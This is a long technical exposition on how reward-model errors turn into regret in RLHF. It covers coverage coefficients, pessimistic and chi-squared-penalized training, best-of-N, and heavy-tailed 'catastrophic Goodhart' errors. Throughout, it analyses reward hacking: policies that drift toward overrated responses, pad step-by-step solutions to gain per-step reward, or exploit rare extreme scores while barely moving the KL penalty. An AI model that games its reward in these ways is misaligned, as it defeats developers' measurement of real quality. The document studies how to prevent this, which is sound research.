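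### Small steps and fresh measurements

The algorithm with a guarantee in terms of C* is older than Munos's bounds. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced conservative policy iteration, which replaces only a fraction α of the current policy in each round:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′,

where π′ is an approximately greedy policy. The analysis rests on an identity for the gap between the optimal policy and the current one:

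J(π*) − J(π) = E[A_π(s,a)]/(1 − γ).

Here J is a policy's expected total reward. The advantage A_π(s,a) is the gain from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, compared with following π from s onward. The average is over the states the *optimal* policy visits and the actions it takes there, so large advantages elsewhere do not contribute to the gap.

The algorithm draws starting states from ν, runs the current policy from them, tries out actions and observes what follows. It stops when no policy offers an average advantage of 2ε or more over the states that the current policy visits, where ε is the error of the greedy step. Since every run begins in ν, the current policy spends at least a share 1 − γ of its discounted time there. Combining this with the identity gives

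loss ≤ 2ε · C*/(1 − γ)².

A full greedy step can move the agent to states where nobody has measured advantages, and performance can drop sharply. After a small step, the agent mostly visits the same states as before, so the measurements stay relevant, and the algorithm measures the advantages again before the next step. In the corridor, the agent would try the side room, observe a reward of zero and stay out.

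Conservative policy iteration can take far more computation to reach its guarantee than policy iteration with full steps. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 1% of the largest possible value, Scherrer's upper bounds are about 460 rounds for policy iteration with full steps and about 713,000 for conservative policy iteration. When Scherrer ran the original conservative algorithm on a problem with 100 states, it took several million rounds to stop.

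Scherrer therefore left conservative policy iteration out of his main experiments and tested faster variants on about 800 small, randomly generated problems. Standard policy iteration had the worst average performance and the most variable results. A method called PSDP∞, which stores the policy from each round and runs them in reverse order, did best overall. It has almost the same guarantee as conservative policy iteration and needs about as many rounds as the standard method, but its memory use grows with every round. The differences between algorithms shrank as the transitions became more random, which fits the theory, because random transitions keep all the constants finite. Scherrer cautions that the comparison of bounds assumes the same ε for every algorithm, and some may have a harder fitting problem than others.

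### What carries over to reward models

These bounds concern errors in estimated values, which can change from round to round. A reward model's error e stays fixed. Suppose a planner finds the policy π̂ that is exactly optimal for r̂. A policy's total reward is its average reward over discounted visits, divided by 1 − γ, so the derivation for a single choice carries over with one extra factor:

regret ≤ (E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e])/(1 − γ),

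where the averages run over the states and actions that each policy visits. If the reward error is never larger than one point, the loss at γ = 0.99 is at most 200 points, compared with 19,800 for value errors of the same size. The other factor of 1/(1 − γ) came from feeding each round's errors into the next, and a fixed reward gives exact planning nothing of that kind to accumulate. Munos proves a similar bound, 2/(1 − γ) times the remaining error, for value iteration that settles on a fixed estimate.

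On the staircase, a one-point reward error can at worst make the penalty for staying look one point smaller than it is and the penalty for each step down look one point larger. The policy would then stay only where the true penalty for staying is two points or less, so it would never accept a penalty of 198 points per step, and its loss could not exceed 200 points.

A reward error is worse in one respect than the value errors that Farahmand and colleagues studied. Those errors fade as later rounds replace them, but a reward error never fades because the same error enters every round.

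The reassuring result about C* does not carry over either. If ν is the data on which developers fitted the reward model, the inequality above gives

regret ≤ (Ĉ + C*) · E_ν[|e|]/(1 − γ),

where Ĉ is the counterpart of C* for the learned policy. Suppose the reward model in the corridor is exact at every door but gives 1.1 points for each step spent in the side room. Its average error on the training data is zero and C* is 1, yet the side room seems to be worth 108.9 points and the policy goes in. Ĉ is infinite. Conservative policy iteration avoids this trap by observing the true reward of the actions it tries. A policy trained against a fixed reward model observes only the model's scores, so taking smaller steps towards the side room would just delay its arrival. Fresh human judgements of what the current policy produces would come closer to what Kakade and Langford's algorithm does.

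Ordinary RLHF with one score per response is simpler still, because the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the problem ends after that one action. The factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears and only the single-choice inequality remains. Even if each token is treated as an action and each unfinished response as a state, the reward error still enters only once when the only reward is a score for the finished response. The training data can still differ from the learned policy's responses, and coverage coefficients measure that mismatch.

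The multi-step theory becomes relevant again when developers add a learned critic, such as the second network in PPO. If the critic's training targets include its own later predictions, its errors feed back as they do in value iteration. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) gives a bound for such training that includes both a concentrability coefficient and the factor 1/(1 − γ)². The paper proposes letting the updates consider only a restricted set of policies. A smaller set lowers the coefficient but may exclude the best policy, and the bound has a separate term to account for that.

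Better optimization methods have not clearly removed the concentrability coefficient. *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) studies methods that penalize each update for departing from the previous policy. In the analyses with the fastest convergence, the coefficient always multiplied the critic's approximation error, and the paper left open whether this could be avoided. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) extends guarantees like those of Kakade and Langford to arbitrary function classes. Earlier guarantees mostly covered problems small enough, or nearly small enough, to represent in a table.

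Rewarding individual steps also makes the problem multi-step again. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on judgements of each step of a mathematical solution with models trained on judgements of the whole solution. Step-by-step supervision did significantly better at every amount of data when the models chose the best of 500 solutions. This tested only selection among finished solutions, so it doesn't show how step errors accumulate while a policy trains on them. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard coverage assumptions, learning from whole-solution judgements is statistically no harder than learning from step judgements, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps, though that factor could still be large for long solutions.

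If a policy maximizes the sum of its step rewards, the errors in those rewards add up. A step error of at most 0.1 over 50 steps can produce a regret of 10 points, while the same error on a single final score can produce only 0.2. A constant error is harmless when the number of steps is fixed, but when the policy decides how many steps to write, an extra 0.1 points per step rewards it for padding its solutions.

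## How far can distribution shift magnify a reward model's error?

A developer can measure a reward model's error on the reference policy's responses, but regret depends on its error on responses from the trained policy and a good comparator policy. If training makes the policy always write a response that the reference policy writes once in a thousand attempts, an error on that response counts a thousand times as much as it did in the measured average. Coverage coefficients bound this magnification.

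### The change-of-measure bound

For a single prompt, let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which a policy π makes response y more common. As long as the reference policy occasionally writes everything that π writes, an average over π is a weighted average over π_ref:

E_π|e| = Σ π(y) · |e(y)| = Σ π_ref(y) · w(y) · |e(y)|.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

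E_π|e| ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) · √(E_ref[e²]).

Since π_ref · w = π, the average of w² over the reference policy equals the average of w over π, which is the coverage coefficient C(π). The average of e² is the mean squared error ε². So

E_π|e| ≤ √(C(π) · ε²).

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy. For a policy that always produces the same response, it is 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference policy.

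In the three-response example, a policy trained on model A always writes y₃, which the reference policy writes 1% of the time, so C is 100. The mean squared error is 0.01, and the bound is √(100 × 0.01) = 1. Model A overrates y₃ by one point, so the bound is exact. Cauchy–Schwarz gives equality when |e| is proportional to w, meaning that the errors are largest on the responses whose probability the policy has raised most relative to the reference. Model C has the same squared error, but its policy always writes y₁, for which C is only 1.11, so the bound is 0.105. The actual error is 0.03.

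Applying the bound to both policies in the regret inequality gives

regret ≤ (√C(π̂) + √C(π*)) · ε.

For models A, B and C this comes to 1.33, 0.67 and 0.44, while the true regrets are 0.8, 0 and 0.3. The bound rightly puts A last but rates the harmless model B as worse than C, because taking absolute values throws away the fact that equal errors cancel. A small change repairs this. Write ē for the average error on the reference policy's responses. Then

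E_π[e] − ē = E_ref[(w − 1)(e − ē)] ≤ √(C(π) − 1) · (standard deviation of e).

Model B's error has a standard deviation of zero, so its bound is now zero as well.

C(π) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, χ², as usually defined. Two papers by Audrey Huang and coauthors use half this value, D, so C = 1 + 2D. A 2026 paper on reward shift calls the square root of C, √(1 + χ²), the "coverage coefficient". For the policy that always writes y₃, the usual divergence is 99, the halved one is 49.5, and the square-root coefficient is 10.

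### Three measures of coverage

The simplest coefficient is the largest value of the ratio w(y) over all responses. It can be far larger than the average ratio C(π). Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise writes a response that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts. The largest ratio is 10,000, but C(π) is about 101 because the policy seldom writes that response. Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that the largest ratio can be exponentially large even when the average ratio is modest.

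Neither number depends on the reward model. Two reward models with completely different mistakes get the same coefficient if the policy is the same. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a coefficient that does take the possible mistakes into account. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, write it for prompts and responses. Let R be the class of reward functions that the developer might end up with, and let

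Δ(y,y′) = [r*(y) − r*(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)]

be the amount by which a function r underrates y relative to y′. The coefficient for a target policy π and a baseline policy π′ is

the largest value, over r in R, of E[Δ(y,y′)] / √(E_data[Δ(y,y′)²]),

or zero if that is negative. In the numerator, y comes from π and y′ from π′. In the denominator, both come from the comparison data. The coefficient therefore answers a practical question. Among the mistakes that this class of reward models can make, how large can the error on the target policy be if the error on the data is small?

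Suppose the reward functions in a class differ only in how many points they give per word. The reference policy's responses average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and the target policy always writes 300 words. The root-mean-square difference in length between two responses from the data is about 71 words, so the coefficient is 100/71, or 1.41. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 points on the data's pairs can therefore become at most 0.14 points on the target policy. This bound holds even if the reference policy would hardly ever write the target policy's exact sentences, because a reward model from this class that mis-scores 300-word responses also mis-scores 250-word responses, which are common in the data.

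Of the three, this coefficient comes closest to measuring the shape of the error. Model A's mistake, a large error on one rare response and none anywhere else, is impossible in the class above, which lowers the coefficient. Zhan and colleagues show that for reward functions that are linear in several features, the coefficient is at most the distance between the policies' average features, measured relative to how much the features vary in the data. If the class contains every possible function, isolated errors become possible again and the coefficient rises to the square root of the largest ratio. It never exceeds that value when the baseline policy is one of the two that produced the data.

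The coefficient is still a maximum over a whole class of reward models, set by the worst one. It also requires the true reward to be in that class, and nobody knows how to compute the maximum for a large neural network.

### What no method can avoid

Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that poor coverage of good responses limits every method. For any algorithm and any C* of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error ε² and a comparator policy with coverage coefficient at most C* for which

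regret ≥ ¼ · √(C* · ε²).

For example, a reference policy might write 100 responses equally often, and the reward model might give them all the same score when one is actually a point better than the rest. The mean squared error is then 0.01, a policy that always writes the best response has C* = 100, and the theorem's bound is 0.25. The scores contain no information about which response is best, so any algorithm has to guess and loses 0.99 points on average, however much computation it uses.

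Here the reward model underrates a good response, an error that Jin and colleagues' term "intrinsic uncertainty" describes. The theorem is about guarantees, so a reward model with this squared error doesn't necessarily cause this much regret.

### How pessimism removes the cost of the learned policy's coverage

Plain maximization has a second drawback, the term √C(π̂). If the reference policy in the model A example wrote y₃ only once in a million attempts, the root-mean-square error would fall from 0.1 to 0.001, and a policy that always writes the good response y₂ would still have a coverage coefficient of about 11. But the reward model would still rank the overrated y₃ first, so plain maximization would still lose 0.8 points.

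The reward model's scores determine which responses the learned policy comes to favour. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this decision-dependent misspecification. A guarantee for plain maximization of the scores must therefore allow for any policy they might favour. Lee and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of coverage of every policy that is optimal for some function in the reward class.

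Pessimism avoids this by subtracting from each policy's score the most that the reward model could have overrated it. Suppose a developer knows that the error's standard deviation is at most ε. Define the cautious gain of a policy as

E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂] − ε · √(C(π) − 1).

By the centred bound above, the cautious gain never exceeds the policy's true gain over the reference policy, and it falls short by at most 2ε√(C(π) − 1). If π̂ has the highest cautious gain, then

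true gain of π̂ ≥ cautious gain of π̂ ≥ cautious gain of π* ≥ true gain of π* − 2ε√(C* − 1).

So the regret is at most 2ε√(C* − 1), which does not depend on C(π̂). For the model with the one-in-a-million response, this bound is 0.006 points, whereas plain maximization loses 0.8. Lee and colleagues give the same bound, with their estimate of the reward model's error in place of ε. This upper bound matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so √(C* · ε²) is the right order of magnitude when only the squared error is known.

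Pessimism does better than plain maximization with the original model A, but worse with model B. With ε = 0.1 and model A, the pessimistic policy is just the reference policy, because the scores vary less than the possible error. Its true reward is 0.522, compared with zero from plain maximization. Model B ranks everything correctly, but a developer who knows only that ε is at most 0.1 gets a policy that writes the best response 14% of the time instead of 9%. Its true reward is 0.542, while plain maximization would have reached 0.8. The penalty can't be weaker for B than for A, because it depends on the size of the error and not on where the error lies.

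Lee and colleagues also note that the method is hard to carry out because it requires knowing the error level and the coverage coefficient of every candidate policy. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), earlier methods for pessimism in RLHF mostly train several reward models and combine their scores. The paper proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each response, so that a policy can discount responses with uncertain scores.

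### Chi-squared and KL penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, take a more practical route and replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. The policy maximizes

E_π[r̂] − (β/2) · (C(π) − 1).

This works because, for any positive β,

ε · √(C(π) − 1) ≤ (β/2) · (C(π) − 1) + ε²/(2β).

The right side minus the left is a perfect square, so it can't be negative. The penalty therefore covers everything by which the reward model might have overrated the policy, apart from the constant ε²/(2β). Repeating the earlier chain of inequalities gives

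regret ≤ ε√(C* − 1) + (β/2) · (C* − 1) + ε²/(2β).

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting β = ε/√(C* − 1) balances them and brings the total back to 2ε√(C* − 1). A developer who doesn't know C* can make β proportional to ε, but the bound then grows linearly with C* instead of with its square root.

The two penalties lead to differently shaped policies. The optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty is

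π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability rises in a straight line with its score, while under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, a KL penalty may allow a response to become about 22,000 times as common. Under a chi-squared penalty the limit is about 11.

Model A shows what this can mean. For each penalty, the table uses the β that gives the highest true reward.

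| Policy | Share of y₁ | Share of y₂ | Share of y₃ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.522 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.22 | 67% | 26% | 7% | 0.542 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.032 | 0% | 84% | 16% | 0.675 |

The reference policy writes the mediocre y₁ ten times as often as the good y₂. Under the KL penalty, y₂ overtakes y₁ only if β is 0.13 or less, and at 0.13 the worthless but overrated y₃ gains on y₂ by a factor of about 4.6. The chi-squared penalty makes y₂ about 9 times as common and y₃ about 16 times as common, so y₃ gains much less on y₂. With either penalty, a small enough β still makes the policy write only y₃.

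One favourable example doesn't prove that the KL penalty fails in general. Huang and colleagues (2024) start with a problem that has four possible responses. Half the time, the reference policy writes a safe response worth half a point. It writes each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset. One rare response is worth a point and the other is worth nothing. The rest of the time, the policy writes a fourth response, which is also worth nothing. There is about a 14% chance that the dataset contains neither rare response, and the fitted reward model may then mix the two up.

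A policy that always writes the safe response has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so a good method should do nearly as well as that policy. With a KL penalty and β below 1/(2 log n), the trained policy writes the worthless rare response at least as often as the safe one and loses about a quarter of a point or more, no matter how large n is. With a chi-squared penalty and β near 1/√n, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

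The four-response problem only rules out small values of β. At n = 1,000 the threshold is 0.072, and a KL penalty with β = 0.145 would give a policy that writes the safe response 94% of the time. The paper uses a more complicated construction to show that no value of β works for some problems. A KL penalty can therefore fail to meet the guarantee, but a developer who tunes β on an ordinary problem may never notice.

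The paper's algorithm, χPO, fits a policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which works the same way and has a KL penalty built into its formula, by replacing log w with w + log w. For a target regret of δ, the number of comparisons χPO needs grows as C*/δ². That number also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which the paper describes as unavoidable under the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is much better than another, annotators choose it nearly every time, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

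These guarantees suggest that overoptimization is partly caused by the algorithm. The data may contain enough information to match a well-covered policy even when plain maximization on the same data produces a bad one.

### Pessimism at inference time

Huang and colleagues (2025) apply the chi-squared penalty without training. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N responses from the reference policy, gives each a score r̂, and picks the λ for which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average one. It then goes through sampled responses, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and outputs the first one accepted. Responses with higher scores are more likely to be accepted, but unlike best-of-N, the algorithm doesn't always output the one with the top score.

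The number of samples needed is roughly the range of the rewards divided by β, times a logarithmic factor. Imitating a KL-penalized policy by sampling in the same way can take exponentially many samples. Because β sets the level of caution separately from N, the guarantee still holds if a developer draws more samples than needed. In best-of-N, N controls both the search for good responses and the exposure to the reward model's errors.

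The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of elementary-school math problems, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy and N = 8,192. The figures are the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.61 ± 1.13 | +0.87 ± 0.94 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.10 ± 1.08 | +5.61 ± 0.92 |
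| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.12 ± 0.95 | +12.03 ± 0.90 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.12 ± 0.96 | +12.44 ± 0.88 |

Pessimism prevented a clear loss with the weakest reward model but produced no clear gain, and it made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison also somewhat favours pessimism, because the table reports pessimism at its best β but best-of-N at a fixed N.

The paper plausibly attributes the small differences to how GSM8K is graded. Each answer is either right or wrong, and the optimal policy spreads its probability over the right ones. For that policy, the largest ratio equals the average ratio, and the theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N does well in that case. Tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, would be a better test.

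### Prompts can shift too

So far the prompt has been fixed, but developers may collect comparisons on different prompts from those that users later send. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the change-of-measure argument to prompts and responses together. They show that the gap between a policy's average score and its average true reward is at most

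√(1 + χ²) · ε,

where the divergence compares the policy's prompts and responses with those in the reward model's training data. They then split the multiplier into two:

√(1 + χ²) ≤ C_prompt · C_policy.

C_prompt is the root-mean-square ratio of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in the data. C_policy is the square root of the response coverage coefficient for the prompt where that coefficient is largest.

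For example, suppose medical questions make up 5% of the labelled prompts but half of the prompts in use. Then C_prompt = √(0.5²/0.05 + 0.5²/0.95), or about 2.3. If C_policy is 10, the error can grow by a factor of up to 23. Labelling more medical questions would reduce C_prompt, and labelling responses closer to what the current policy writes would reduce C_policy. Tang and colleagues recommend considering both, but don't derive a rule for dividing a labelling budget between them.

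The analysis allows the labelled responses to come from a mixture of policies. If 10% of them come from the current policy, every response is at least a tenth as likely under the mixture as under the current policy. The ratio of current to mixture probability therefore can't exceed 10, and C_policy is at most √10, or about 3.2, however far the policy has moved from its starting point. The reward model still needs enough new labels to fit the new responses well.

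### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to correct for the shift without new labels. As the policy changes, they retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, multiplying the loss on each pair by

w(y_chosen) · w(y_rejected).

Importance weighting gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy, so with unlimited data the method finds the reward model in its class that best fits the current policy's responses. With limited data, the bound on the excess loss is proportional to the largest weight. Poor coverage makes the fit noisy, because a few pairs with very large weights dominate it.

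In the experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses. The policies learned to summarize Reddit posts, and the gold model compared their summaries with reference summaries. Training paused every 100,000 samples to refit the reward model.

| Starting model | Win rate, standard training | Win rate, corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
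| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The gains were smaller on a chatbot task, at about three percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the reweighting, because the method also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy at every stage. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training reached 59.6%, moving the reference point alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain didn't require a new reward model.

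The weights were also almost uniform. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues used a version of the ratio that can't exceed 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight was therefore about 1.002, and a pair that had become 17,000 times rarer counted only about 1% less than before. Larger exponents, which are closer to the theory, also beat standard training but did no better than the smallest. The experiments support refitting the reward model and moving the reference point in stages, but they give little evidence that importance weighting corrects the reward model's errors.

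### Are the bounds too loose to use?

The main objection to all these bounds is that probability ratios for whole responses are enormous. If the ratio averages 1.05 for each token, regardless of the tokens before it, then over 200 tokens C(π) is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and its square root is about 130. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 could then become an error of 13 points, so the bound is uninformative if rewards run from 0 to 1.

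Such a policy has a KL divergence of only about 5 nats from the reference policy, roughly the same as best-of-400, whose coverage coefficient is about 200. C(π) is always at least e^KL. With an error of 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous once C(π) exceeds 100. This is true of every policy more than 4.6 nats from the reference policy, a distance that policy gradient training often exceeds.

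The ratio for each token is much smaller than the ratio for the whole response, but Zhan and colleagues show that it isn't a valid substitute in general. They construct problems in which the ratio is C at every step and C^H over H steps. They also prove that when people compare only whole sequences, good coverage of each step can still leave a loss that no amount of data removes. The more encouraging result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* must rest on different assumptions.

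One reply is to use coefficients that depend on the class of reward models. In the word-count example, the coefficient stays at 1.41 however rare each individual text is. Real reward models probably behave somewhat like this, since they score responses by features that many texts share. But a large network can also represent an isolated error on a strange text, so taking the worst case over everything it can represent gives enormous ratios again. A useful coefficient would cover only the reward models that training is likely to produce, and nobody has a good description of that smaller class.

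The other reply is to look at the actual error instead of the worst one with the same average size. Cauchy–Schwarz is an inequality only because it ignores how the errors and the ratios line up. Keeping that information gives an exact equation:

E_π[e] − ē = ρ · √(C(π) − 1) · (standard deviation of e),

where ρ is the correlation between w and e over the reference policy's responses. With a coverage coefficient of 17,000 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a correlation of 1 means an error of 13 points, but a correlation of 0.01 means 0.13. For model A's policy, which always writes y₃, the correlation is exactly 1.

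A developer can't assume that ρ is small, because training favours overrated responses and so tends to increase ρ. But after training, the developer can estimate the left side of the equation, E_π̂[e], directly, without any ratios. People grade a few hundred responses from the trained policy, and the developer compares those grades with the reward model's scores after putting both on the same scale. The other term in the regret bound, the error on the comparator's responses, is harder to check, because the developer can't sample from a good policy without first finding one.

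## Do rare large errors do more damage than common small ones?

The answer depends on how hard a developer optimizes. Models A and C from the three-response example have the same squared error, but A badly overrates one rare response while C makes small errors on common ones. With model A, best-of-N returns the worthless y₃ whenever the N draws include it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. Otherwise it returns the good y₂ if it can, so its expected true reward is

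0.8 · 0.99^N − 0.3 · 0.9^N.

With model C, it returns the mediocre y₁ almost every time once N is above 2 or 3.

| N | Chance that the draws include y₃ | True reward with model A | True reward with model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.619 | 0.500 |
| 14 | 13% | 0.626 | 0.500 |
| 46 | 37% | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.293 | 0.500 |

Model A does better than C from N = 2 to N = 46 and worse at larger N. A peaks at N = 14 because y₂ is nine times as common as y₃, so it usually appears in the samples first as N grows. Loosening a KL penalty reverses the models' order, as raising the scale of the scores did.

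A second example separates the size of an error from its frequency. Suppose a share δ of responses are s points worse than the rest, which are all equally good, and the reward model scores the bad ones slightly higher. The squared error is δs², and best-of-N loses s · (1 − (1 − δ)^N) points on average. The two reward models below both have a squared error of about 0.01.

| Error | Loss at N = 10 | Loss at N = 1,000 |
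|---|---|---|
| 13% of responses, overrated by 0.28 points | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 0.13% of responses, overrated by 2.8 points | 0.04 | 2.0 |

The common error does about six times as much damage as the rare one at N = 10, but the rare one does about seven times as much at N = 1,000. For a fixed squared error, the most harmful error of this kind occurs about once in N draws. A much rarer error usually doesn't appear in the draws, and a much more common one has to be small to keep the squared error the same.

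### How best-of-N regret grows with N

In their paper on best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Let rewards run from 0 to R, let C* be the coverage coefficient of the comparator policy, and let ε² be the mean squared error. Once N is somewhat larger than C*, and up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R · C* · log(R/ε)/N + √(N · ε²).

The first term is the risk that the draws contain nothing as good as the comparator's responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss caused by the reward model's errors. Best-of-N can return only a response it has drawn, so its probability of returning any given response is at most N times the probability of getting that response in a single draw. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and the change-of-measure bound on the second term is √(N · ε²).

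If we set R = 1, C* = 10 and ε = 0.01 and ignore the constant and the logarithm, the bound is lowest near N = 160, at about 0.19, and rises to 1 by N = 10,000. Even that minimum is well above the best the data allows, √(C* · ε²), which is only about 0.03. When N is tuned, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error by a factor of 10 lowers the bound by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10.

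Huang and colleagues also show that a better proof could not remove this weakness. For any large enough N, they construct a problem where the regret is at least about √(N · ε²), even though the reference policy covers good responses well. For every N, there is also a problem where the regret is at least about ε^(2/3). As in model A, the first construction puts the errors on responses that the reference policy rarely produces and that appear among the N samples only when N is large. Best-of-N does better if the comparator's largest probability ratio, C∞, is small. The first term then shrinks exponentially with N, and a well-chosen N reduces the regret to about √(C∞ · ε²), up to a logarithmic factor.

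The bound, √(N · ε²), is the same for any two reward models with equal squared error, so it can't distinguish A from C. It is loose for C, because it passes 0.3 at N = 9 and C's regret never exceeds 0.3.

### Why ordinary tests miss rare errors

A developer who tests a reward model on ordinary samples may see no sign of an error that later dominates. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank responses by score and consider Q(u), the average true reward of responses at percentile u. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then a weighted average of this curve:

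V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

At N = 64, the top 1% of scores carries 47% of the weight. If two reward models have the same curve except in the top share δ, their results under best-of-N differ by at most the range of true rewards times 1 − (1 − δ)^N. The difference stays small until N is near 1/δ. In the model A example, suppose y₃ deserved its top score and had a true reward of 1. The average true reward would then rise by only 0.10 under best-of-10, but by 0.63 under best-of-100. Good results at N = 10 are therefore weak evidence of good results at N = 100, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of responses tested.

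Labelling more samples from the base model may not help either. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes a simulation in which the base model reaches a harmful state only once in a hundred samples. Labelling the base model's samples left regret at or near its original value at every labelling budget. In one setting, regret was still 3.39 after 64 of these labels, while 64 labels spread over the rare states reduced it to zero.

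### When accuracy is enough

In one case, the average share of correct rankings does determine how much damage the errors do. Suppose the error is independent of the true reward and both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ for the error and σ* for the true reward. The share of the variance in scores that comes from true reward is

ρ² = σ*²/(σ*² + σ²).

For a random pair of responses, the difference in score and the difference in true reward then have correlation ρ. Two normal variables with correlation ρ and mean zero have the same sign with a known probability, so

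accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Wen and colleagues state the same relation as an integral and solve it numerically.

The same ρ² fixes how much of a gain in score is real. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward of a response with score r̂ is

E[r* | r̂] = E[r*] + ρ² · (r̂ − E[r̂]).

At 75% accuracy, ρ² is one half, so a response that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. A high score is never more likely to reflect luck than quality, and true reward keeps rising with the score.

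Under these assumptions, best-of-N with an exact reward model gains σ* times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives as just below √(2 log N) for large N. With an imperfect reward model, best-of-N gains ρ times that amount.

| Accuracy | Share of the score gain that is real (ρ²) | True gain relative to an exact reward model (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
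| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The errors here are normally distributed, so their standard deviation determines how common large errors are, and rare large errors don't need to be measured separately. Accuracy can be misleading only if the errors have a different distribution or depend on the true reward.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove six theorems about the effects of heavy-tailed reward model errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

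Their first theorem is about distributions in general. For any heavy-tailed distribution, another one exists whose mean is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from the first is as close to zero as you like. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the chance of exceeding it to c/t, which adds about c or more to the mean. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(score > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the number of nats needed to raise the average score by a given amount falls towards zero as t rises. The table gives the approximate number needed to add 10 points this way.

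| Chance of a score above t | KL cost with t = 1,000 | KL cost with t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, t^(−3) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential, e^(−t) | 9.9 | 10 |
| Normal, roughly e^(−t²/2) | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

A policy can therefore write ordinary responses almost all the time and an absurdly overrated one very rarely, and the KL penalty will barely change. But the coverage coefficient of the power-law policy rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty on the same policy would be large.

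The second theorem covers light tails, where a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean. The possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

The third theorem extends the first to language models. A language model adds one token at a time and the score depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some policy. So if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an enormous average score and almost no KL divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, the second theorem implies that such a policy gains almost no true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

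These three results hold without assuming anything about how errors relate to true reward, but they prove only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and that a policy with a much larger KL divergence and better responses could score equally well on the penalized objective. They think the bad outcome is more likely when a developer fixes the KL divergence, because making a rare exploit more extreme adds little divergence, while improving ordinary responses adds more. Capping the reward rules out the problem, but a cap can distort the objective if real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as stock-trading profits are.

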